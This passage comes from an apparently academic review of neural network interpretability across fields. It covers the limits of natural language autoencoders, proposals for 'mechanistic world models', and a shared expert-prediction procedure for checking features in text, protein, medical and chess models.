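Translating features into language would give every field the same kind of explanation, and natural language autoencoders already do this for networks that can write. Apart from invented details, the main weakness is that a fluent text may misdescribe an unfamiliar feature by using familiar words. Supporters reply that they can test a text by editing it and steering the network with the edited version, and Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would add new words where existing ones don't fit. Both replies are more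 convincing for language models. For example, someone could train a new "word" for a network that reads medical codes, but couldn't ask the network what the word means.

Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) argue in *From Observation to Insight* that interpreting an ordinary network explains the model and not the world. No method of interpretation can find laws that a network never learned. In one study they cite, networks predicted the paths of planets accurately, but probes found no sign that the networks had learned Newton's laws. Posner and colleagues propose building networks that are interpretable from the start. Their "mechanistic world models" would learn a small library of mechanisms, each consisting of variables and a rule for how they change, and reuse those mechanisms across many systems.

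Larger ordinary networks may learn such mechanisms anyway. Posner and colleagues call this an open question, but would rather design for explanation than wait for it to emerge. According to Sharkey and colleagues, past attempts to force networks to have interpretable activations often reduced performance. They suggest adjusting a trained network as a less demanding alternative to training from scratch. Designing for explanation would not help a hospital that needs to understand a network it already uses.

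### One method or a shared procedure

Parts of the method can be the same in every field. Researchers have used nearly identical formulas to train dictionaries on models of text, proteins and patient histories. They can also use the same controls, such as random networks, repeated training and simple baselines.

A single method for the whole task seems unlikely, because two pairs of requirements conflict. A method that treats every input alike can't handle columns and missing values correctly, since a zero can mean "not measured" in one table and "none" in another. Features without names are also harder for experts to check, because by definition they don't match existing knowledge. People in each field therefore have to supply information about the data and something to compare the features with.

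| Field | Who can judge an explanation | What they can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Anyone who knows the language | New sentences, including near misses |
| Proteins | Biologists | Curated databases and laboratory experiments |
| Single cells | Biologists | Gene sets and cells with altered genes |
| Heart signals | Cardiologists | Standard measurements of the trace |
| Patient records | Clinicians | Later test results and outcomes |
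| Chess | Grandmasters | The moves of a stronger player |

A shared procedure is more realistic. Researchers would state what the columns, gaps and time steps mean, choose a decomposition that can represent them, and run the common controls. They would then show an expert inputs that activate a feature and similar ones that don't, and ask which of a new set will activate it. This test works for features without names, and for graded features if the expert estimates how strongly each input will activate them. Researchers also learn more from it than from asking whether a label sounds right, because the expert's predictions can be wrong. For patient records, experts would probably need software to help them compare thousands of values, and that software would influence which patterns they notice.
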